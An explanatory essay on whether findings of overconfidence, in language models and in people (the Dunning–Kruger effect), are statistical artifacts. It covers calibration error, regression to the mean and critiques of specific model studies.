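# Statistical artifacts in findings of AI overconfidence

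## What an overconfidence finding measures

Researchers call an AI model overconfident when it gives its answers a higher probability of being right than the fraction that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy than older ones, even though they made fewer errors. Psychologists have studied the same tendency in people since at least 1960 and have long argued about which results are evidence of it.

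A recent result shows what is at stake. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put several thousand questions to eleven language models, with the main analyses fixed in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. (Weighting the published results for each question set by its number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, so the levels move but the nine-point gap stays.)

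The nine-point gap may reflect a bias. That interpretation requires that the stated numbers represent probabilities, the answer key is right, and the questions are a fair sample of whatever the claim is about. It also requires that a model without the bias would be unlikely to show the same gap.

### Where the two numbers come from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of getting a confidence score out of a language model. Four of them ask the model to state its confidence, ten read it from the model's internal probabilities, and thirteen measure how much repeated answers agree.

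The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Michael and colleagues asked for a number from 0.0 to 1.0. On multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. The wording of the request affects the reported confidence, and so does the apparent source of the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses paired prompts that present the same answer as either the model's or the user's. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to score the same fixed answers again using equivalent prompts, and the scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. These changes are for single answers and can partly cancel in a mean, but they are not small compared with a gap of 0.09.

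Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, without asking it to state a number. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The Anthropic paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a variant called P(True), in which the researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and takes the probability of the token "True".

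These scores depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only that text, for five open models on four datasets. After a bare question, the mean token score was 0.149, and scores were below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the mean was 0.732, and scores were above accuracy in all 20. The models therefore looked underconfident or overconfident on the same answers, depending on the preceding text. Michael and colleagues ran into a further problem with step-by-step reasoning. Once the reasoning has named option C, the probability of the token "C" largely reflects the sentence before it.

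One can estimate a model's confidence by sampling its answer to the same question several times and measuring the share of answers that match. This method assigns high confidence to an error that the model makes every time. When Meyer and colleagues tested two models on 100 trivia questions, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are very small, but they show that models do sometimes repeat an error consistently.

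Researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing each answer with a key and labeling it right or wrong. This is nearly automatic for multiple choice. Free-text answers need a matching rule, and Kim and Kang's default accepts an answer if, after some tidying, it equals a reference answer or either string contains the other. Sometimes the researchers set the accuracy themselves. In one of the six question sets behind the 88% and 79%, the models rated prewritten answers, about half of them deliberately false, so every model's "accuracy" there was 52%.

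### The gap and the calibration error, on ten answers

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Positive values mean overconfidence and negative values underconfidence.

Calibration is more demanding. A model is calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the answers it gives confidence p are correct. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) describes the usual plot of calibration, the reliability diagram, which shows the observed frequency of correct answers against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on or near the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence.

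Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions using only three confidence levels, and each level has its own bin.

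| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| All ten (mean 0.76) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.16 |

The gap is 0.76 − 0.60 = +0.16. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20. They differ because the underconfident bin lowers the gap but raises the ECE. ECE has no sign, so a model that understates every probability by 0.20 gets the same ECE as one that overstates every probability by 0.20. A high ECE alone therefore does not show overconfidence. Michael and colleagues report both measures, with an extra bin for answers at exactly 1.0.

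### Several claims under one word

"Overconfident" can mean that the average gap is positive, as in the table, or that the model's most confident answers are wrong too often. The second can happen even when the average gap is zero. If a model states 0.9 on half its answers and gets 80% of those right, and states 0.5 on the other half and gets 60% right, its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.7. But someone who acts only on the 0.9 answers will find that 20% are wrong, when the stated confidence implies 10%.

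Two further claims are that overconfidence is larger on hard questions than on easy ones (the hard–easy effect, which Michael and colleagues also found) and that it is larger in weaker models. Either can be true without the other. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) makes two such comparisons separately, subtracting actual from perceived performance either for one model across domains or for each model averaged over all domains.

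Two models can differ in ECE only because they differ in accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q, so its ECE is |accuracy − q|. If two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40. The weaker model is more overconfident, in the sense that its 0.9 is more misleading. But both models express the same confidence in every answer, so the difference in ECE doesn't show that the weaker one is worse at judging its own answers.

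A model's ability to judge its own answers is called discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance. The ten answers above contain 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and their AUROC is 15/24, or about 0.63. Subtracting 0.16 from every confidence would close the average gap between confidence and accuracy but leave the AUROC unchanged.

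Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination either. A model that reports 0.79 confidence on every answer and is right 79% of the time has zero gap and zero ECE, but its confidence does not help identify its mistakes. Discrimination varies widely among real models. After correcting benchmark errors, Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

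In psychology, *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. In overestimation, a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. In overplacement, she thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty that a belief is accurate, as when the ranges people are 90% sure of contain the true value less than half the time. Asking "how sure are you that this answer is right?" cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is correct. Nearly all the findings about language models rest on questions of this form. Moore and his coauthors acknowledge this limitation in the study with the nine-point gap.

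### Comparing with a model that lacks the bias

An artifact is a pattern that the measuring procedure produces even when the bias it is supposed to reveal is absent. Researchers can look for one with a null simulation, in which they generate artificial data from a model without the bias and check whether the same analysis still produces the pattern.

*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes how to test calibration. The tester keeps the model's confidences but replaces the correctness labels with simulated ones, so that an answer with confidence 0.95 is marked correct with probability 0.95. The tester then computes the calibration measure on the simulated labels, repeats the simulation perhaps a thousand times, and counts how often the simulated value exceeds the real one. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the result as a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram, showing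 how far a calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance.

For the ten answers in the table the calculation can be exact. A calibrated model with those confidences would show a gap of +0.16 or more about 17% of the time, and an ECE of 0.20 or more about 39% of the time. So the table, which looked like a clear case, is weak evidence of anything. (Its average ECE under calibration would be 0.15, because ECE counts chance misses in both directions as error.)

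Researchers can define "a model without the bias" in more than one way, and their choice of definition matters more than the arithmetic. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) allows for this with a resampling method that draws the outcomes from whatever relation between confidence and accuracy the researcher assumes, which need not be perfect calibration.

Suppose instead that the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right plus random error that averages zero. This model is unbiased but noisy, so it is not calibrated. If its true chance is 0.7 on every question, but its stated confidence is 0.9 on a random half and 0.5 on the rest, the gap between average confidence and accuracy is zero. The reliability diagram still shows overconfidence of 0.2 at the top and underconfidence of 0.2 at the bottom, and the ECE is 0.20. These results justify rejecting calibration,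 but not concluding that the model leans toward overconfidence.

Sorting answers by result produces a similar pattern even in a calibrated judge. A model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is overconfident by 0.7 on the questions it missed and underconfident by 0.3 on the ones it got right. Moore and Healy's theory includes a subtler version. Their quiz-taker has a prior expectation of her score and, after the quiz, an unbiased but imperfect sense of how she did. Her best estimate lies between the two. If she expected 5 out of 10 and gives that expectation a weight of 0.3, she will on average guess 2.2 when her true score is 1 and 7.8 when it is 9. Her reasoning is correct, but she still overestimates her score on hard quizzes and underestimates it on easy ones. In their experiment, 82 students averaged 0.71 out of 10 on hard quizzes and guessed 1.50.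 On easy quizzes they averaged 8.86 and guessed 8.64.

In a third null, confidence is unrelated to correctness. Critics of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the lowest performers overrate themselves most, have relied on simulations of this kind. An article from McGill University argues that a real psychological effect "cannot be rigorously replicated using random noise", and that the Dunning–Kruger pattern can be. But people whose self-ratings are random noise have no idea how well they did, so reproducing the pattern with such data does not show that self-assessment is sound. It shows that the graph cannot be used to distinguish poor self-knowledge specific to the unskilled from poor self-knowledge that everyone shares. In their own simulations, Cobeta and Greenberg (*Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real?*, 2024) call the pattern fake when it comes from a noisy test taken by people who rate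 themselves without bias, and real but possibly rational when people with little evidence place themselves near the average.

If a calibrated model averaged 88% confidence over the study's roughly 6,300 questions, and the questions were independent, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 of a point around 88%, so chance cannot explain the nine-point gap. Noise that averages zero cannot produce the gap either, unless the ends of the confidence scale cut the noise off on one side. A model with no self-knowledge could easily produce it, since nothing ties its average confidence to its accuracy, but Michael and colleagues also found that accuracy rises strongly with stated confidence, which would not happen with such a model. None of the three null simulations covers the answer key or the choice of questions. The choice of questions matters, because the same models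 were underconfident on average on two of the six question sets.

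## Regression to the mean in the Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger pattern gets its name from four experiments on Cornell University undergraduates. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave students a test, asked them how well they had done, and compared their estimates with their scores. In the first experiment, 65 students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The other three experiments tested logical reasoning (45 students), English grammar (84) and a set of logic puzzles (140). Students estimated their percentile rank among their peers, where 50 means exactly average. In the last three experiments, they also estimated how many questions they had got right.

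Kruger and Dunning then ranked the students by score, split them into roughly equal quartiles, and plotted each quartile's average actual percentile and average self-estimate. The line for actual percentiles climbs steeply, while the line for self-estimates is much flatter. Students in the bottom quartile scored around the 12th percentile on average and put themselves around the 62nd. In the logical reasoning experiment, students in the top quartile scored at the 86th percentile on average and put themselves at the 68th. Students in the bottom quartile thought they had answered an average of 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, but their actual average was 9.6. Those in the top quartile estimated 14.0 and averaged 16.9.

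Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people carry a "dual burden". Writing a correct sentence takes the same knowledge of grammar as noticing an incorrect one, so a person who lacks it makes mistakes and also fails to see them. They argued that students in the top quartile underestimated their rank because they knew how they had done but assumed that everyone else had done well too. When these students graded five classmates' grammar tests some weeks later, they raised their estimates of their own rank. The bottom quartile graded the tests less accurately and did not lower their estimates.

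### Why the gap slopes downward

Kruger and Dunning knew about regression to the mean, and wrote that it "virtually guarantees" some overestimation among the lowest scorers. A short calculation gives the amount. Let x be a person's score and c the score they think they got, so that the overconfidence gap is c − x. The slope of the gap on the score is their covariance divided by the variance of the score:

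slope = cov(c − x, x) / var(x) = r × s_c / s_x − 1

Here r is the correlation between self-estimates and scores, and s_c and s_x are their respective standard deviations. The average self-estimate rises by r × s_c / s_x points for each extra point scored. If this value is 1, the gap is the same for everyone. If it is less than 1, low scorers have a larger gap than high scorers, so the slope of the gap against score is negative. Since r is always below 1 in practice, the slope is negative unless self-estimates are more spread out than scores, which they seldom are.

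We can test this with the published figures from the joke experiment. The correlation was 0.39, the mean self-estimate was the 66th percentile, and the test statistic implies that self-estimates had a standard deviation of about 18, compared with about 29 for percentile ranks. Self-estimates therefore rise by about 0.25 points for each point of actual rank. The bottom quartile sits 38 points below the middle, so a straight line puts its self-estimate at about 66 − 0.25 × 38, or the 57th percentile. This is close to the 58th percentile that Kruger and Dunning observed, and the calculation doesn't assume that the bottom quartile is any worse at judging itself than the rest.

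A stronger, popular version of the criticism holds that the effect has nothing to do with psychology. Blair Fix argues this in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022), on the blog Economics from the Top Down. The gap is self-assessment minus test score, so anyone who plots it against the score is partly correlating the score with itself, which Fix calls autocorrelation. To demonstrate this, Fix generates unrelated random test scores and self-assessments for 1,000 imaginary people and gets a Dunning–Kruger plot with a bigger effect than the original.

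The algebra is right, but the conclusion does not follow. Random self-assessments have r = 0, so the slope is −1. On a percentile scale, the bottom quartile averages 12.5 and its random self-assessments average 50, a gap of 37.5 points. The gap is real, because the simulated people are near the bottom and, on average, place themselves in the middle. One reader objected under the post that data without the effect would come from people who know exactly how good they are. For them c = x and the slope is zero, even though the score still appears on both sides of the comparison. So Fix's simulation, like the random noise in the McGill article, cannot show that poor performers judge themselves well.

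### Luck in the score and weak self-estimates

The slope can be negative even if everyone knows their own ability perfectly, because a test score is partly luck. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with mean 60 and standard deviation 15, and their reliability is 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance comes from real differences in ability and the rest from luck. Suppose also that everyone reports their true ability. The bottom quartile by score averages 40.9, which is 19.1 points below the mean. Part of that gap is bad luck, so the group's true ability averages only 0.7 × 19.1 = 13.3 points below the mean, or 46.7. They report 46.7 on average and look 5.7 points overconfident. The top quartile looks 5.7 points underconfident for the same reason.

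The trouble is that the analysis uses one score twice. Bad luck on the test helps to put a person in the bottom group, and it also lowers the number that the researcher subtracts from the self-estimate. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call this double-dipping. (Comparisons of AI models can have the same flaw.)

The 5.7 points are an error only if people were asked how many questions they got right on this particular test. In that case they overestimated the number, but only because they could not know how luck had affected their score. If they were asked about their ability, they answered correctly.

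Self-estimates can also depend only weakly on ability itself. People with only a vague sense of how they did will tend to guess something moderate, so their guesses will vary less than their abilities. The table shows both mechanisms for the same bell curve of scores.

| Assumption | Gap, bottom quartile | Gap, top quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability 0.7; everyone reports their true ability | +5.7 | −5.7 |
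| Perfectly reliable score; self-estimates rise 0.4 per point of ability | +11.4 | −11.4 |
| Reliability 0.7; self-estimates rise 0.4 per point of ability | +13.7 | −13.7 |
| As in the row above, with every self-estimate 8 points higher | +21.7 | −5.7 |

A researcher can remove the part of the gap due to luck by ranking people on one test and computing the gap from a second, because bad luck on the first test doesn't lower the second score. The gap then disappears in the first row of the table and shrinks from 13.7 to 8.0 points in the third. The remaining 8 points persist because they come from people's vague sense of their own ability. People in the bottom quartile do overrate themselves by that much, but they form their self-estimates by the same rule as everyone else in the example.

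### The asymmetry and the replies

Kruger and Dunning thought regression could not fully explain the effect for two reasons, one of which was that the miscalibration was asymmetric. They argued that regression alone would make the top quartile as miscalibrated as the bottom one, but the bottom quartile was nearly four times more miscalibrated.

*Unskilled, unaware, or both* (Krueger and Mueller, 2002) attributes the asymmetry to regression combined with a general optimism, since most people rate themselves above average whatever their skill. (Krueger and Kruger are different people.) Together, the two effects make low scorers overestimate themselves by more than high scorers underestimate themselves. In the last row of the table, the ratio is nearly four to one, although all the simulated people judge themselves in the same way. The line fitted to the joke experiment shows a similar pattern,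 with the bottom quartile overestimating by about 45 points and the top quartile underestimating by about 13. In Krueger and Mueller's own replication, the asymmetry disappeared when they statistically removed either the regression or the optimism. They also tested several variables that might have linked low scores to inflated self-estimates, and none of them did.

Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal that an unreliable test could contribute to the pattern but could not fully explain it. Later work supports this. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a study by Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), who asked economics students to estimate their exam performance but ranked them by their grades in earlier courses. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) corrected for unreliability statistically, and the bottom students'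 overestimates hardly changed.

These checks address only luck in the test score. They don't address the weak relationship between self-estimates and scores, so the regression account predicts that the effect will survive them. Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* traces the confusion to Krueger and Mueller's paper, which made both arguments without clearly separating them, and to a reply that addressed only the argument about reliability. Ackerman, Beier and Bowen made the other argument, about weak self-estimates, with a simulation in the same year. They drew 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19 and sorted them into quartiles. The bottom quartile averaged −1.22 on the simulated test and −0.21 on the simulated self-report, in units of about one standard deviation.

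Dunning fairly objects that calling the pattern regression only relabels it. The label doesn't explain why people's estimates follow their performance so loosely, and the misjudgments have consequences whatever their cause. He cites a group of over 1,100 medical students, among whom those who got a D+ or lower on their final exam had expected a B− on average. That error is real and could matter to patients, but it does not show that weak students are worse judges of themselves than strong ones.

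Another of Dunning's examples has the same problem. Of 95 medical students learning CPR, 36 failed, and only three of them realized it before they saw a video of themselves. To tell whether unskilled students are especially unaware of their failures or students are optimistic in general, one would also need to know how many of the 59 who passed had feared that they had failed.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found a way to distinguish between the two explanations. People tend to be pessimistic about their rank on tasks that feel hard, and regression toward a pessimistic average should reverse the pattern. According to McIntosh and Della Sala, Burson and colleagues made a quiz harder by demanding very precise answers. The worst performers then estimated their rank fairly accurately, while the best performers greatly underestimated theirs. Changing the +8 in the last row of the table to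 −8 produces the same reversal, with gaps of +5.7 and −21.7. The dual-burden explanation does not predict this reversal. Burson and colleagues' account, which combines noisy self-estimates with a general bias in either direction, is known as "noise plus bias".

Kruger and Dunning also based their case against regression on the last of their four experiments. After 140 students had taken the logic test and rated themselves, half of them learned how to solve such puzzles. Everyone then reviewed their own answers and estimated their scores again. Among students in the bottom quartile, who had solved an average of 0.3 of the 10 puzzles, the trained ones lowered their average estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression due to luck cannot explain such a change, since the test scores were already fixed.

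But the training more or less taught students how to solve the test problems. Anyone who learns this will estimate a past score better, which in the formula only raises r. The result is good evidence that these students overlooked their errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that they made worse use of what they did know.

Kruger and Dunning also reported that "metacognitive skill" explained the link between low scores and inflated self-ratings. They measured this skill by asking students to mark each of their ten answers as right or wrong, then counting the correct marks. This measure is hardly separate from the inflated self-ratings it is meant to explain. If students average 0.3 right answers but believe that 6.3 are right, they must misjudge at least six answers on average, so they can grade at most four correctly. The untrained bottom quartile graded an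 average of 3.5 correctly.

### Whether poor performers judge themselves worse

A better test would look for patterns that regression and optimism cannot produce. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) proposed two. If unskilled people have less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the line that relates self-estimates to ability, and that line should curve, rising more steeply among the skilled than among the unskilled. Neither prediction depends on the line's overall slope or on how optimistic people are.

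Gignac and Zajenkowski applied both tests to measured and self-rated intelligence. The usual quartile plot showed a Dunning–Kruger effect, but the line relating the two measures was essentially straight and the scatter was no greater at the low end. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they had rescaled the self-ratings. The reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, reports that Hiller's preferred scaling gives no evidence for the effect either.

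Later studies have found much the same. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 281 people in which the quartile method showed the effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the new tests gave some support only for verbal intelligence. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of creative thinking, with 425 and 317 people. The effect appeared in every condition with quartiles, but the other methods showed no consistent sign of it. The paper also points out that wider scatter does not show whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves, so looking for a bend in the line is the more direct test.

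A sample of a few hundred people may be too small to reveal a slight bend, however, because the bend would show at the extremes, where there is the least data. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, planned for 4,000 participants per study because their simulations suggested that this many would detect the effect a little over 80% of the time.

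Their model treats a person as a statistician studying their own performance. The person starts with a prior belief about their ability, θ, and about the difficulty of a question, β. They then form an impression of whether each answer was right, and each impression is wrong with probability ε. Leaving aside a correction for guessing, the chance that they believe an answer is right is

P(believes right) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

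Bayes' rule combines these impressions with the prior to produce an estimate of ability. Even if ε is zero, so that every impression is correct, the prior pulls the estimate toward the middle, as in Moore and Healy's theory. A more optimistic prior raises the whole line, and a larger ε flattens it. None of these effects requires low performers to judge themselves differently from high performers. To represent the dual burden, Jansen and colleagues built a second version in which ε falls as the score rises, which bends the line.

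They then repeated two of the 1999 experiments online, analyzing results from 3,515 people on grammar and 3,543 on logical reasoning. The version with the dual burden fitted the results better both times, by a margin that chance would very rarely produce. Dunning cites this as confirmation of the original theory.

The difference is small, though. In grammar, the best fit has ε falling from 0.45 for someone who gets every question wrong to 0.35 for someone who gets every question right. In logic, it falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Letting ε vary reduced the squared error of the model's predictions by about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic, and the two versions of the model look nearly the same on a quartile plot. Jansen and colleagues also had to infer ε from one overall estimate per person, because participants did not rate individual answers. Guessing could account for some of the bend. On a 20-question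 test with five options per question, pure guessers average 4 right with a standard deviation of 1.8, so differences among the lowest scores are mostly due to luck, and self-estimates cannot reflect them.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (*Skill and self-knowledge*, 2022) did collect confidence for every answer, and they fixed their main analyses in advance. Their 151 participants were current or former university students, most at Edinburgh. In each puzzle, participants saw a grid of nine shapes with one missing and chose which of two candidates completed it. The first 48 puzzles were a baseline measure of skill. Another 90 test puzzles measured performance, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each one. At the end, they estimated their score on the test puzzles and their rank among 100 students.

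The pattern appeared even though skill was ranked using separate puzzles, so luck on the test could not create it. Baseline skill had a correlation of −0.57 with the error in estimated rank and −0.43 with the error in estimated score. Which group made the larger errors depended on the direction of the average bias, as noise plus bias predicts. Participants overestimated their rank on average, and the worst performers made the larger errors. They underestimated their scores, guessing 62 on average when the mean was 78 (on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect), and the best performers made the larger errors.

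The confidence ratings allowed McIntosh and colleagues to separate two things that the dual burden account conflates. *Metacognitive sensitivity*, like AUROC, measures discrimination. It has a ceiling, because somebody who has little information about which option is correct also has little information about whether they chose it. *Metacognitive efficiency* accounts for this ceiling by comparing a person's sensitivity with what an ideal judge would achieve using the same information that went into the answers.

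Poor performers had lower sensitivity, which correlated with performance at 0.66, but their efficiency was no lower. After six people with extreme values were excluded under a rule set beforehand, the correlation between efficiency and performance was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.05), so if skilled people make better use of what they know, the advantage is very small. The finding also fits that of Jansen and colleagues, because ε would be expected to be higher for low performers if they just have less information to judge by.

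Poor performers were also less confident than good ones. Their average confidence in their answers was about 2.3 out of 4, the same as the best performers' confidence in their own wrong answers. McIntosh and colleagues interpret this as appropriate humility. That may be right, but the poorest performers were barely above chance, and no point on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain" corresponds to being right 55% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether their confidence was too high for their accuracy.

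The last step was a path analysis, which divides the link between skill and estimation error into parts that run through different variables. For estimated rank, the total was −0.54, of which −0.69 ran through performance and +0.15 through the metacognitive measures. Differences in insight therefore slightly weakened the pattern. The result for estimated scores was less clear. No single path was significant in the planned model, although a simplified version agreed with the result for rank. A strong path through performance is also partly a product of arithmetic, because the estimation error is calculated by subtracting the performance score.

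McIntosh and colleagues then reported that a model with performance alone was overwhelmingly better by AIC, a measure that balances fit against complexity. This adds little, because AIC can rank models only if they describe the same data. The score fell by roughly 1,300 to 1,400 points per variable removed, whichever variable they dropped, which suggests that the models described different data.

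In an earlier experiment by the same group, people pointed at dots that flashed on a touchscreen, and the less accurate ones overestimated their success more. The researchers then gave larger dots to inaccurate people and smaller dots to accurate ones, so that everyone hit about half. McIntosh and Della Sala report that the inaccurate people were still worse at judging their individual attempts, but they no longer overestimated themselves more than the others did.

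Both camps accept that poor performers can be overconfident for reasons other than regression when they follow a wrong rule. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested for 20 years at 5% compound interest. The right answer is £265, but people who think that money grows in a straight line confidently say £200, while people with no theory are more aware that they don't know. McIntosh and colleagues allow for the same exception, though they expect it to be rare. The logic puzzles in Kruger and Dunning's last experiment may have been one such case, since students who scored 0.3 out of 10 and thought they had scored more than 5 were probably not guessing.

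## Dunning–Kruger claims about language models

Researchers have looked for Dunning–Kruger-style overconfidence in language models since at least 2023, when Aniket Kumar Singh and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the correctness of their answers and described a "confidence–competence gap". Later studies report the full Dunning–Kruger pattern. The main ones tested models on programming questions, on fact-checking and on general benchmarks.

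The slope formula applies to models as well as people, so confidence that barely changes is enough to produce the pattern. But the formula assumes that confidence and accuracy are measured in the same unit and that the accuracy figures are correct, and each of these studies violates one of those assumptions somewhere.

### Relative confidence in programming questions

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tested six models, ranging from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. To measure absolute confidence, the researchers had the model give a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. To measure relative confidence, they showed it two questions at a time and had it pick the one it was more confident of answering. They converted these choices into a score for each question using Elo, the chess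 rating system, with the preferred question treated as the winner of a game. They also tried TrueSkill, a similar system that tracks how uncertain each rating is.

Absolute confidence and accuracy are both on a probability scale, so subtracting one from the other makes sense. Elo ratings are not probabilities, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1:

relative confidence = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

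S is a question's rating, and S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest ratings. Rescaling gives 0 to the question the model is least sure of and 1 to the one it is most sure of, even if it is almost certain of both. In ordinary Elo, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at its starting value, here 1,000. If the highest and lowest ratings are about equally far from 1,000, the average after rescaling is about 0.5, however good the model is.

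Suppose a strong model's chance of being right varies evenly between 0.85 and 0.95 from question to question, a weak model's varies between 0.25 and 0.35, and both estimate their chances perfectly. Rescaling gives both an average relative confidence of about 0.5. The strong model is right 90% of the time, so it looks underconfident by 0.40, while the weak one is right 30% of the time and looks overconfident by 0.20. Two models with perfect self-estimates therefore produce a Dunning–Kruger pattern. In the study's graph, the line for relative confidence crosses the line for accuracy, and the study suggests that better models may become underconfident, but the rescaling would tend to make the lines cross even without any underconfidence.

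The study's correlations also don't use its own definition of overestimation. The text defines overestimation as perceived minus actual performance, but the tables give the correlation of accuracy with absolute confidence minus relative confidence, a difference between two measures of confidence that doesn't involve accuracy. The correlation is also positive, at 0.775 by Spearman's method, which compares only rank orders. Taken at face value, this means "overestimation" is larger where performance is better, the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger effect. The researchers say this at one point, but elsewhere they treat a higher correlation as a stronger effect. They therefore conclude that training a model on a single programming language, which raised the correlation to 0.921, strengthened the effect.

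One table gives these correlations in separate rows, across the 37 languages and across the six models. The rows are identical for three kinds of correlation and their p-values, including a rank correlation of 0.775 with p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Six models can be ordered in only 720 ways, so even a perfect match in rank has a two-sided p-value of 2/720, or about 0.003, which is some 150,000 times the printed value. The printed value does fit a correlation of 0.775 across 37 languages, so the row for models is probably a copy of the row for languages. The same three correlations also appear as the baseline for the training experiment, which used eight languages and a different dataset.

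The graphs of absolute confidence are more believable. Mistral and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, show confidence that exceeds their accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence is closer to its accuracy. The gap is also wider in rarer programming languages such as COBOL and Prolog. The researchers leave open whether the cause is a mechanism that models share with people, a different mechanism, or a purely statistical effect such as regression to the mean.

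### Verdicts counted as confidence

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated true or false. They measured confidence by a "certainty rate", the share of claims that a model plainly called true or false, rather than asking the models for a confidence number, which they considered unreliable. Answers containing a word such as "probably" did not count as verdicts. Accuracy was the share of verdicts that were right.

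GPT-4o's verdicts were up to 89% accurate, but its certainty rate was below 40%. The smallest Llama-2 model had a certainty rate of up to 88% and an accuracy of around 60%. Qazi and colleagues treated accuracy as actual ability and the certainty rate as perceived ability, and concluded that weak models overestimate themselves and strong ones underestimate themselves.

But the two percentages measure different things. A fact-checker who knows the truth about 40% of the claims, and gives a verdict on only those, would have an accuracy of 100% and a certainty rate of 40%. This person would appear to underestimate their ability by 60 points, even though they knew exactly which claims they could judge.

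A model's caution alone can move it from one end of the Dunning–Kruger pattern to the other. Suppose a calibrated model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and it gives a verdict only when that chance reaches a threshold.

| Threshold for giving a verdict | Certainty rate | Accuracy of verdicts | Certainty rate minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 75% | +25 points |
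| 60% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 90% | −50 points |

The model's knowledge of the claims and of itself is the same in every row. The last row is close to the published figures for GPT-4o.

Qazi and colleagues repeated the comparison with other measures of ability. The pattern remained when they used scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model can't raise its MMLU score by declining hard claims, but its certainty rate still isn't an estimate of that score. Another measure counted every non-verdict as a success, so a model that never gives a verdict would have 100% ability and 0% perceived ability.

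The comparison also confounds model size with developer. The models that Qazi and colleagues identify as overconfident are from the Llama-2 and Mistral families, and those they identify as underconfident are from OpenAI, so the difference may partly reflect how each company trains its models to hedge. The prompt also affects the comparison, because telling the models to act as professional fact-checkers made the smaller ones give many more verdicts but hardly changed the OpenAI models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which the researchers tested only with that prompt, was accurate without being especially hesitant, giving a verdict on 72% of claims and getting 84% of those right.

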